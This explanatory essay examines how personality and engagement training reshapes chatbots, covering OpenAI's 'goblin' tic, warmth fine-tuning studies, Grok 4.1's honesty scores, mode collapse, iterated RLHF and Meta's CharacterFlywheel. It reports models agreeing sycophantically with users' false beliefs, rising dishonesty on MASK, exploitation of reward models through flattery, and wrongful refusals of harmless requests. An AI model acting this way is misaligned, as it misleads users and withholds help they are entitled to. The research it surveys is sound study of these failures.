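After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts that staff began to look for verbal tics, and that a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked them to check those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming at the time. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, and a rare word can nearly triple in frequency without most users noticing.

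The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that they were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. The Nerdy system prompt explains part of this, since it told the model to use language playfully and to enjoy the strangeness of the world.

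OpenAI had also trained its models to adopt this personality, using a reward signal for the Nerdy style. The investigators used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare replies the model wrote to the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy reward scored the replies containing those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. This percentage doesn't measure how large the advantage was, but as with agreement, a small one could have been enough to change the model's behaviour.

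The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as creature words became more common in Nerdy replies during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in replies without the prompt. In a hypothetical case where mentions go from 10 to 30 per 1,000 Nerdy replies and from 0.1 to 0.3 per 1,000 other replies, both rates triple, although the words are still rare outside the Nerdy personality.

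OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could spread the habit. Some of the playful replies that earned high rewards mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often. Developers then reused some of the model's replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns by imitation, and this strengthened the habit. The examples used to train GPT-5.5 included many mentions of goblins and gremlins. They also mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which OpenAI counted as tics too, but it found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

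OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, which, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". Such an instruction hides the habit without removing it from the weights. OpenAI also published a command for users who want to run Codex without the instruction.

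### How far the evidence establishes the cause

Comparing replies to the same task gives the best evidence that the Nerdy reward was responsible, because it rules out the possibility that some tasks tend to produce both goblins and high scores. It doesn't show that the reward favoured the word "goblin" itself. Replies that mentioned goblins may have been more whimsical in other ways, and the reward may have favoured that whimsy. Either way, training would make mentions of goblins more common.

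Some of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. Mentions fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, but that personality's responses had contained two-thirds of them, so mentions would have fallen by about that much even if the reward had played no part. OpenAI also doesn't report retraining a model without the Nerdy reward while keeping everything else the same, an experiment that would have shown how much of the rise the reward caused.

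It is also unclear whether the habit reached ordinary replies through the shared weights during reinforcement learning, through the reuse of replies as training examples, or both. The habit rose in parallel with and without the Nerdy prompt, which suggests that shared weights played a part, and goblins appeared in GPT-5.5's training examples, which suggests that reuse did too. The remedy depends on the route, because filtering examples would not stop the habit from spreading through shared weights.

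Hamilton and Mimno traced another habit, a stock "Elias/lighthouse" pattern in machine-written fiction, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data, according to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026). Anyone can search text for patterns like this, or for the emoji that Meta's models came to overuse, so they are easier to spot than a loss of frankness or accuracy.

### Training models to be warmer

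In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested how changing only a chatbot's tone affects its accuracy. They defined warmth as the degree to which a model's replies lead users to see it as well-intentioned, trustworthy, friendly and sociable.

The researchers took 3,667 ChatGPT replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each in a warmer style, instructing it to keep the meaning and factual accuracy. They checked a random sample of 50 rewrites against the originals. Then they fine-tuned five models on the warm replies: two versions of Llama, one of Mistral, one of Qwen, and GPT-4o. An automatic measure of warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they used the models from that point. Human raters confirmed that the new versions seemed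 warmer.

Both versions of each model answered questions on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models gave wrong answers between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task. The warm versions were wrong more often on every task, by between 4.9 percentage points (general knowledge) and 8.6 (medicine).

The researchers also added remarks to the questions, some expressing a feeling or an attitude towards the chatbot and others suggesting a wrong answer. In one example, a user who feels low asks whether the Earth is flat and says they think it is. The original model corrects the user, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

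| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the chatbot | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract says error rates rose by 10 to 30 points, but these averages, which draw on about 440,000 answers, are mostly near or below the bottom of that range. The increases are still large relative to the original error rates, averaging 60% across tasks on questions without added remarks. Sycophancy accounts for only part of the 11-point increase when users stated a false belief. Roughly two-thirds of that gap would have existed anyway, because the warm models were less accurate even without the false belief.

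Ibrahim and colleagues ran several checks on whether warmth itself caused the rise in errors. Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so they trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates rose by as much as 3 points and fell by as much as 13, and they made fewer errors than the warm versions throughout. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Instructing a model to be warm, without training, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

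The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who relied on these tests would have concluded that only the tone had changed.

The experiment is the clearest evidence that one trait can affect another, because the researchers changed the style deliberately and compared each model with its own original. It does not show that every kind of warmth reduces accuracy. The warm and cold rewrites may differ in more than warmth, and companies do more elaborate training than having a model imitate a few thousand replies. In the tests described earlier, several Claude models almost never agreed inappropriately, although nobody measured how warm they were. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may pick up the link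 from human conversations, where kindness and honesty often conflict, or from earlier training in which raters rewarded kindness over correctness. Developers might break the link by rewarding warmth and accuracy together or by training on examples of kind disagreement, but the researchers tested neither.

### Grok 4.1's preference gain and honesty scores

A similar pattern appeared in a commercial model that xAI announced in November 2025 (*Grok 4.1*, 2025). xAI trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning to improve its style, personality, helpfulness and alignment, using other AI models as reward models to judge its replies. During the first two weeks of that month, xAI quietly gave early versions to a growing share of users and ran blind comparisons, in which users preferred the new model to the previous one 64.78% of the time. That is a lead of about 0.61 points on the Bradley-Terry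 scale, far more than any version in *CharacterFlywheel* gained over its predecessor.

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published on the same day, reports worse results for honesty and sycophancy. To measure honesty, xAI used MASK, a set of 1,000 questions. Testers put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, ask separately what it believes, and count how often its statement contradicts its belief. The sycophancy test, from Sharma and colleagues, has a user suggest a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure.

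| Measure | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1, reasoning first | Grok 4.1, answering directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty on MASK | 43% | 49% | 46% |
| Sycophancy | 7% | 19% | 23% |

Sycophancy rose much more than dishonesty. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the rise in dishonesty is about 2.7 standard errors for the version that reasons first but only 1.3 for the other, a rise that could easily be due to chance.

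The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* suggests that greater empathy may have made the model more sycophantic. The warmth experiments make this plausible, but xAI's figures can't establish it because Grok 4.1 differed from its predecessors in many ways besides its personality training, including its reward models and extra training on specific knowledge and capabilities. xAI also says it trained the new model to be honest and less sycophantic, and that this worked. That claim is compatible with the table if something else in the update increased sycophancy by more than this training reduced it, but xAI doesn't report how the model would have scored without the training.

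The preference figure and the honesty scores may not describe the same pair of models. Users compared preliminary versions of Grok 4.1 with whatever model was then in production, while the model card compares Grok 4.1 with Grok 4. Users may also have preferred the new model for reasons unrelated to sycophancy, such as better creative writing or fewer factual errors, which xAI says it reduced. To isolate the effect of the personality reward, xAI would have to train two versions from the same starting point, one with the reward and one without, and run the same tests on both.

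xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a more direct remedy for a later model, in which a language model judges the severity of undesirable behaviour during training, such as deception or sycophancy, and the system lowers the reward accordingly. The card uses a modified version of MASK, so we can't tell from its honesty scores whether xAI reversed the earlier decline. Few developers would have anticipated a side effect like the goblins, and penalties of this kind work only on side effects that developers anticipate.

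### Why familiar replies crowd out the rest

A persona should be consistent in manner, but users want varied jokes, stories and advice from it. Training can narrow both manner and content because a reward model scores them together. Researchers call the result mode collapse, in which the model keeps producing a few of the many kinds of reply it could give. Averaging over users with different tastes can also make a persona bland, but replies would narrow even if all raters had the same taste, as long as they liked familiar text.

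Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this preference typicality bias. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what they have met before, and that they judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. As a measure of how familiar a reply is, the researchers used its probability p under the reference model, which has learned what ordinary text looks like. They assume that ratings produce a score of

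score = true quality + α × ln p

where α is the strength of the bias. Since training reweights replies by e^(score/λ), a reply's new probability is proportional to

p^(1 + α/λ) × e^(true quality/λ)

When several replies are equally good, only the first factor affects their relative probabilities. Suppose a model tells five equally good jokes about coffee 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of the time. With α = 0.5 and λ = 0.25, the exponent is 3, and the most common joke rises to 49% while the rarest falls to 1.8%. With λ = 0.1, the figures are 69% and 0.1%, even though the jokes are still equally good. A perfect reward model would not prevent this, because it would reproduce the raters' preference exactly.

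*Verbalized Sampling* measures the bias using 6,874 pairs of replies from a public dataset. People had rated the two replies in each pair as equally correct, but they tended to rate the more typical one as more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. Equally correct replies may still differ in clarity, so part of the measured bias may be a preference for better writing. The estimates also use the probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole reply. For replies of 100 tokens, the equivalent α would be about 0.006. The data therefore support the direction of the effect better than its size.

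### Where variety disappears

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) looked for the stage of training at which a model's replies lose variety. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after every stage. For each prompt in 15 tasks, they generated 16 replies and measured how much these differed in meaning. The table shows how variety changed in two models: Think, which reasons before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. Each change is a percentage of the base model's variety. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains on comparisons between replies without a separate reward model.

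| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38% | 34% |

The largest loss of variety came from supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences, so typicality bias can't be the main cause here. Some of the comparisons used for DPO also came from GPT models rather than people. Think was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million examples written by only two other models. Instruct started from the fine-tuned version of Think, and training on answers from more varied sources restored some of the lost variety. Models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites a study by Liu with the opposite result, in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. These results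 are consistent if the loss at each stage depends on the data, as Karouzos and colleagues conclude.

The loss of variety is easiest to see in creative writing. Sixteen stories from the base model were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, but after training the figure was about 2.6. An AI judge still rated the trained models' stories above the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. The stories' wording also became more varied while their meanings converged, so a check for repeated phrases could miss the loss.

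On tasks with checkable answers, part of the decline in variety was harmless because it came from the models giving fewer wrong answers. But in a test of following exact instructions, 83% of the decline remained when the researchers counted only correct replies. Collapse is not inevitable, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models are more varied than their target, depending on the model and dataset, and that fine-tuning can bring variety closer to the target whether it starts too high or too low.

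### Attempts to restore variety

The easiest remedy is to change the request. In verbalized sampling, instead of asking for one joke, a user asks for, say, five and the probability of each. Zhang and colleagues report that this made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as a direct request did. Human raters also found the results more varied. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), the average score for pairs of jokes rose from 1.83 to 3.01, and for pairs of poems from 1.90 to 2.39. But asking for several jokes without probabilities already raised the score for jokes to 2.93, so adding the probabilities made little difference. In a separate test, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for many answers.

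Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made after training cannot fix the collapse in variety on their own. They base this on finding that suppressing Think's reasoning left its answers as uniform as before, but that test is too narrow to support the conclusion. According to *Verbalized Sampling*, prompting recovered about two-thirds of a base model's variety, so much of it must remain in the weights. A chatbot could draw on that variety by writing several replies privately and picking one at random, though it would have to generate more text for every message.

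Other researchers have changed the training instead. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make the kind of reply depend on explicit markers in the prompt. *PRISM* (2026) also trains models to vary their answers on demand, and reports that this preserved variety during later reinforcement learning in mathematics and coding. In those fields, a program can check whether an unusual answer is correct. For a joke or a message of sympathy, developers would still need people to judge unusual replies, and typicality bias would lower those replies' ratings.

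## Repeating the loop with fresh feedback

Many of the failures described so far arise because developers optimise a chatbot against a reward model that stays the same. According to *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), reward models trained on fixed data become exploitable once the chatbot's replies drift beyond that data. The natural remedy is to ask people which of the new replies they prefer, retrain the reward model on their choices, and optimise again.

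Optimisation helps this remedy work by making the reward model's errors common enough for people to judge. Suppose the reward model overrates a stock phrase of comfort that appears in one reply in 1,000. In 1,000 comparisons, which contain 2,000 replies, the phrase would appear about twice, too rarely to show what people think of it. After optimisation, it might appear in half of all replies, so about 500 of the next 1,000 comparisons would set a reply with the phrase against one without it. If people dislike the phrase, the retrained reward model will score it lower.

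Fresh comparisons correct only the errors that raters notice. If raters themselves prefer flattery, every new batch confirms the preference.

### What to carry over between rounds

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested the remedy under controlled conditions. As in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a gold reward model stood in for human judges. In each of four rounds, the current chatbot answered 1,000 prompts twice, and the gold model chose between the two answers to each prompt. The researchers then trained a new proxy on these choices and optimised the chatbot against it. The models were tiny, with 410 million parameters for the chatbot and 70 or 160 million for the proxies.

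After the first round, developers have to decide what to keep from earlier ones.

| Carried over | Options tested | What worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Latest round only, a sample from all rounds, or everything | Everything |
| Reward models | Latest only, combined scores, or averaged weights | Little difference with the smaller proxies |
| Chatbot | Latest version, a blend of that version and its starting point, or a reset to the reference model | Reset to the reference model |

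In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that divergence whichever comparisons the researchers kept, provided they reset the chatbot each time. The latest 1,000 comparisons alone gave much better results than the first 1,000 had, so using fresh comparisons helped, as well as having more of them. The first round may have been easy to beat, though, because Gao and colleagues' proxies had needed more than 1,000 comparisons to do much better than chance.

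Gains shrank after the third round, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Some levelling off is inevitable when every round restarts from the same reference model, because a better proxy can only bring the chatbot closer to what a perfect judge would achieve at the same divergence. The plateau therefore suggests that the proxy had become nearly as good as the gold model over that range. A better chatbot could still exist further from the reference model.

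Continuing from the latest version removes this limit but preserves earlier damage, which retraining the proxy doesn't necessarily repair. When Wolf and colleagues did this, the chatbot over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Prolonged optimisation had made its replies less varied, which left few differences for the new proxy to score. Blending the latest version with its starting point produced steady improvement on average, but did not repair the most badly damaged runs.

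### How fresh the comparisons should be

Developers can also update far more often than once per release. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared several update schedules at Google DeepMind, using a chatbot with nine billion parameters. A larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, simulated people's choices.

The slowest schedule collected every comparison of the original chatbot's replies before any training. A second retrained both models from scratch after every 25,600 comparisons, and a third adjusted both after every 64. The most elaborate schedule also updated after every 64 but chose which replies to compare. It generated 16 replies to each prompt, had 100 small networks predict the outcome of each pairing, and showed the simulated rater the pair on which the networks disagreed most. If a prompt asks whether a remark is positive or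 negative, comparing "Positive" with "Positive sentiment" provides no useful information, but comparing "positive" with "Neutral" does.

With this last method, fewer than 20,000 choices produced as much improvement as 200,000 did under the slowest schedule. Asghari and colleagues project that a million choices would match a billion collected the slow way. But they project from a curve in which the win rate over the original chatbot is assumed to approach 100% as data accumulate, so the projection can't be used to judge whether improvement would stop earlier.

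With frequent updating, earlier methods of this kind would improve for a while and then "tank", in the researchers' word. The researchers prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal, which slightly favours whatever the chatbot has just written. Returning to an earlier version or learning more slowly gave worse results.

The same simulator supplied the choices and judged the finished chatbots. The experiment therefore shows how quickly a chatbot can learn one fixed set of preferences, but it doesn't show whether people would like the result.

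### When a chatbot shapes its own judge

In a repeated loop, the chatbot's replies become training data for the next reward model. Ordinary training ignores this and treats the reward model as fixed within each round. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) show that the full value of a reply includes a second term, which measures how adding that reply to the next training set would change the reward model's scores. This term lowers the value of overrated replies, because people's judgements of them will bring their scores down. Without it, the chatbot may keep exploiting the reward model's errors, and retraining on the resulting replies may reinforce them. Gauthier et al. call this "alignment collapse".

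They found it especially likely when the reward model is too simple to represent what people want. As a made-up example, suppose people like a warmth of 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, but the reward model can learn only "warmer is better" or "cooler is better". If the chatbot starts at 3, people choose the warmer replies, and strong optimisation sends it to 10. People then choose the cooler replies, and the next round sends it to 0. More rounds with steps this large never settle at 6, though small steps would end up close to it.

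In a simulation with a known ideal, the ordinary loop moved toward the ideal and then drifted away, while a version with the missing term reached it. That version used the true preferences, which developers never have. For practical use, Gauthier and colleagues estimate the term from the reward model's last two versions. If a reply's score dropped between them, the reply was probably overrated, so the method lowers its score further.

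The researchers tried this on a chatbot with one billion parameters. On 817 test questions, an AI judge preferred the corrected version 242 times and the ordinary version 201 times, with 374 ties. A version that used the true preferences did better, winning 440 to 256. These comparisons cover only the finished models, so they don't show that the ordinary loop had collapsed. The researchers had also frozen all but the last layer of the reward model, which limited what it could learn from new comparisons.

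### From Chai's experiments to Meta's flywheel

Companies with popular chatbots can collect feedback without asking for it. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai Research did this in an app whose characters act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. The company trained reward models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation, whether they would accept a reply without asking for another, or both. The reward model then picked the best of four candidate replies. Chai compared each version with the same chatbot without a reward model.

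| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most was the worst of the three at bringing users back. Both measures are reasonable signs of an engaging chatbot, so a company's choice of model would depend on which measure it used. Irvine and colleagues went through the process once and proposed, as future work, a "fly-wheel" that would alternately retrain the chatbot and the reward model on recent conversations.

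Meta has since documented such a system in *CharacterFlywheel*, which covers 15 versions of the model behind AI characters that users create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and deployed eight more by spring 2025. In each cycle, it sampled conversations with the current version and had annotators choose the more engaging of two replies. It retrained its reward models on all the comparisons so far, then trained a new version, starting again from Llama 3.1. This combination of pooled data and a reset chatbot worked best for Wolf and colleagues, though Meta's reset was only partial because its fine-tuning examples included high-scoring replies from its recent models.

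Meta used two reward signals. The main one came from the annotators' choices. The other predicted users' behaviour, such as whether they would write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. This second signal was easy to exploit. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common, but not after a useful clarifying question. A reward model trained on thumbs-ups therefore favoured flattery and long answers. Meta decided to use such predictions only to help select examples for fine-tuning, and not in the reward itself, where OpenAI had used them for GPT-4o.

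### Eight public versions

Meta tested each public version for seven days, typically giving it to 10% of users and the existing version to another 10%. It reports two measures of engagement. Breadth is the average share of the test's time periods in which a user was active. Depth is the average amount of activity among users who were active at all.

The table also gives the new version's win rate, the share of prompts on which the reward model scored its reply higher than the old version's. Meta calculated this separately for conversations with real users and with internal testers. A dagger marks changes in engagement that are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

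| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users | Win rate, testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4%† | +3.5%† | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4%† | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1%† | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4%† | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

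Meta reports in its summary that seven of the eight versions improved both breadth and depth, but its detailed results are slightly weaker. Breadth and depth each rose in seven versions, but only six versions improved on both, and in four of those both gains were statistically significant. This is still a strong record for changes tested on real users, and much better evidence than a gold reward model can provide.

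If the gains multiplied, version 15 would have 21% more breadth and 74% more depth than version 7, but nobody compared the two directly. Meta shows that total engagement grew over the period but says model updates were not the only reason. A seven-day test is also too short to tell a lasting preference from interest in something new. If half of every change in depth faded after its test, the total gain in depth would be 33% instead of 74%.

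Depth can also rise when nobody writes more, because a new version can change who counts as active. Suppose 50 users send 20 messages each and another 50 send two each, for an average of 11. If a new version drives away half of the light users, the average among those who remain is 14, so depth has risen by 27%. Breadth would fall, so the two measures are more reliable together than either is alone.

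### Version 12 and the 65% ceiling

The reward model gave version 12 the highest win rate on users' conversations, but version 12 was the only version to reduce depth. On testers' conversations, the reward model scored it below the previous version. Meta concluded that it had optimised version 12 past the point where higher scores meant better replies. It decided to keep later win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%.

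The results do not support setting the limit at 65%. Versions 11 and 14 also exceeded that figure on users' conversations, and they were among the most successful. Meta states that versions 13 to 15 respected the new limit, but version 14 reached 68.1%. The limit would have blocked the version with the largest gain in breadth if it had been applied strictly.

The gap between the two win rates is a better warning sign. Version 12 scored 27 points higher on users' conversations than on testers', and no other version had a gap above 11 points. Meta recommends watching for such gaps, but only one of the eight versions clearly failed, so many different rules would have picked it out, and we can't know which would catch the next failure. A second type of reward model, which takes both replies as input together, did not help, because it also picked version 12 on users' conversations, 66.8% of the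 time.

### How quickly reward models go stale

Meta's records also show how soon a reward model needs replacing. Between September and December 2024, Meta trained four successive reward models and tested each on four batches of comparisons. The table shows how often each model predicted the choices of annotators who judged a character's replies while chatting with it.

| Reward model's latest data | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
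|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| October | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| November | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| December | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

Within about a month, the September model was no better than chance on new comparisons. When annotators judged only the last reply in a finished conversation, its accuracy held up slightly better, falling from 72.5% to between 56% and 58%. Retraining restored accuracy on the newest batch without reducing it on older ones, as supporters of iteration would hope. But Meta does not say whether it kept the test comparisons out of the training data, and if it didn't, part of the recovery is memorisation.

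Training against these reward models produced better chatbots, even though the reward models' accuracy fell to near 50% on the new chatbots' replies. One possible explanation is that once a chatbot has learned to give replies that mostly score well, the reward model cannot rank the differences that remain. It could still have been useful for ranking the old chatbot's replies. Meta itself attributes the low accuracy to the changeable nature of live conversation.

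The most direct evidence that fresh data helps comes from an A/B test of two models that Meta trained from the same starting point. One trained on recent conversations with the latest version, and the other on conversations with earlier versions. The first had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. The test varied the conversations used in reinforcement learning but not the comparisons used to train the reward model, so it supports only part of the case for iteration.

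### What disagreement hides

Fresh comparisons are useful only if developers can tell whether the retrained reward model is better. To study this, Meta had three annotators judge each reply pair in a set, then trained reward models on three versions of the data: only the pairs on which all three agreed, every judgement including the contradictory ones, and one randomly chosen judgement per pair.

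Meta's choice of training data hardly mattered. On test pairs with unanimous judgements, accuracy rose clearly, from 66.8% before this training to between 70.6% and 71.0%, depending on the data. The same improvement barely showed on test pairs with one random judgement each, where accuracy started at 59.0% and ended between 58.9% and 60.2%.

So disagreement among annotators did little harm to training, where random errors largely cancel out, but it hid progress in the test. Testing only on unanimous pairs solves this for easy pairs, but leaves out the pairs annotators disagree on, which probably include many of the fine differences that matter late in a persona's development.

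### What produced the gains

Some of Meta's gains had little to do with how the chatbot talked. Version 9 introduced images on request, and Meta credits this feature with a 1.7% rise in breadth over a text-only version, equal to version 9's entire gain on that measure. In version 10, the chatbot began to add images without being asked, and Meta calls this the main reason for that version's gain.

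Version 14 had the largest gain in breadth, and it also answered in the user's language far more often. The rate rose from 58% to 92% for Spanish and from 45% to 90% for Hindi written in Latin letters. Meta doesn't estimate how much this contributed to the gain, but people are surely more likely to return to a chatbot that answers in their language.

Other improvements also came from removing obvious faults. Version 9 wrongly refused nearly half of the harmless requests in a test drawn from users' conversations, and version 14 refused 15%. Meta reduced endless repetition by 58% and stock phrases such as "OMG" by 60%. Violations of a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, according to an AI judge. Iteration suits this work because users encounter the faults, annotators can recognise them, and the next version can be checked for them. But we can learn little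 from this progress about what will happen once the obvious faults are gone and developers have to choose between two pleasant styles.

### Is the process "stable and convergent"?

*CharacterFlywheel* claims its results show that the process is "fundamentally stable and convergent". Its main evidence is that most measures of quality improved over the 15 versions, and that temporary setbacks disappeared within a few versions. For instance, the share of replies that were unbroken walls of text rose from 1.3% in version 12 to 6.8% in version 13, then fell to 0.9% in version 14.

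That is reasonable evidence of stability while the team is monitoring the process. Meta's staff made many of the corrections in what the company describes as a self-correcting process. They chose what to measure, noticed the problems, rewrote annotation guidelines and changed the mixture of training data.

Measures that mattered less to the product did not always recover. On MBPP, a test of basic Python programming, the original Llama model scored 86.0%, version 8 scored 70.0% and version 14 scored 55.8%. On the harder of two mathematics tests, version 14 scored 58.7% against Llama's 68.0%, though it matched Llama on general knowledge. Meta may have been right to accept the loss in programming, since a character on Instagram may not need to write Python. But when developers correct only the faults they care about, a model can get steadily worse in other respects.

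The evidence for convergence is weaker. Gains in engagement should shrink as a process approaches its limit. Meta's largest gains came in versions 11, 13 and 14, after smaller ones in versions 8 to 10. Version 15's gains were modest, which could be the beginning of a plateau or just one small step. Some measures were also still moving. Wrongful refusals on users' conversations rose from 14.9% to 20.4% between the last two versions, and lists appeared in 13.2% of replies, up from 1.2% in version 8. (The main text says these refusals ended below 5%, which contradicts the detailed results.)

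Old habits can also survive in fresh data. Meta removed all emoji from the text given to its reward model, so the model could not directly score them higher, but the average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Meta attributes this to the chatbot copying the style of earlier turns in its training conversations. An earlier version had written those turns, so a new round of training can reproduce that version's habits even when the reward model has been corrected. Meta now cleans the conversations as well as the comparisons.

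Meta compared its public versions only with one another, so even if all these measures had stopped changing, it could not have told how close the versions were to an ideal partner.

### Engagement without a measure of welfare

Meta says its characters serve entertainment, social connection and well-being, but it reports no measure of whether users were better off. It could have asked them, for instance, whether they felt less lonely or regretted the time they spent. Its measure of positive sentiment, which rose from 47% to 63% by version 8, describes the chatbot's replies, not the users' feelings. An increase in depth may mean people enjoyed their conversations more or found it harder to stop.

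*SAGE* (2026) describes a similar loop for Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health support chatbot. The company repeatedly revises Ash's system prompt and tests new versions on users. It excludes versions that do worse on safety or sycophancy, then chooses mainly by how many users return the next day. *SAGE* defends this measure as an adequate proxy because users who engage more with Ash also improve more on a standard depression questionnaire. But people who are getting better may be more willing to keep using the app, so the association does not show that a prompt that brings more users back also helps more of them recover. A trial could test this by giving the questionnaire to users of each prompt being compared.

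## What happens when the same tests are used again and again

A good test becomes less reliable once developers use its results to decide what to build next, even if nobody trains the chatbot on the test's questions. Every score depends partly on the chatbot's real quality and partly on luck, including which questions the test contains and who judges the replies. When developers keep the highest-scoring version, they tend to keep one that was lucky.

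Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants of a persona, measuring each with a standard error of 10 rating points. As with the best of ten replies, the highest score will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which makes it about 15 points too high. On the Elo scale, a 15-point lead means winning 52.2% of comparisons. That is about as large as the bigger gains between early versions in *CharacterFlywheel*, so the developer could record a normal round of progress when nothing had improved. If new people judged the winner on new questions, its score would on average fall back to its true value.

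### When each result guides the next version

Scores inflate much faster when developers use them to design the next version as well as to choose among finished ones. This is called adaptive overfitting, because later choices adapt to earlier results. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates it with an attack on a machine-learning competition in which participants guess hidden yes-or-no answers and see how many they got right. The attacker submits many sets of random guesses, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and answers each question with the majority answer from those sets.

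With 4,000 questions and 1,000 random submissions, the best single submission would score about 52.6%. The majority answers would score about 61%, although the attacker knows nothing about the subject and would get 50% on any other questions. The attack works because each score gives a little information about the hidden answers, and the majority answers combine that information.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, got a similar result from a procedure that a researcher might follow in good faith. They generated 20,000 records with 10,000 random attributes each and labelled the records at random, so no method could predict the labels better than chance. They used half the records for training and kept the other half as a holdout set for testing. They then combined 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both halves.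 The classifier appeared to be more than 63% accurate on the holdout set, but that set was no longer a fair test because they had used it to choose the attributes.

A team designing a chatbot's persona can make the same mistake with a fixed set of test conversations. If it keeps the traits that scored well, drops the rest and then tests those traits together on the same conversations, the result will be too favourable.

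### What a fresh or protected test can guarantee

If developers finish a model before anyone draws the test questions, then with 10,000 questions marked right or wrong, there is at least a 95% chance that the measured accuracy is within 1.4 percentage points of the true value. For 1,000 models finished beforehand, the margin that covers all the scores at once is only 2.3 points. This guarantee no longer holds when a score influences a later model. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, therefore recommends keeping several test sets and turning each one into a validation set, which developers may consult freely, after a round of testing.

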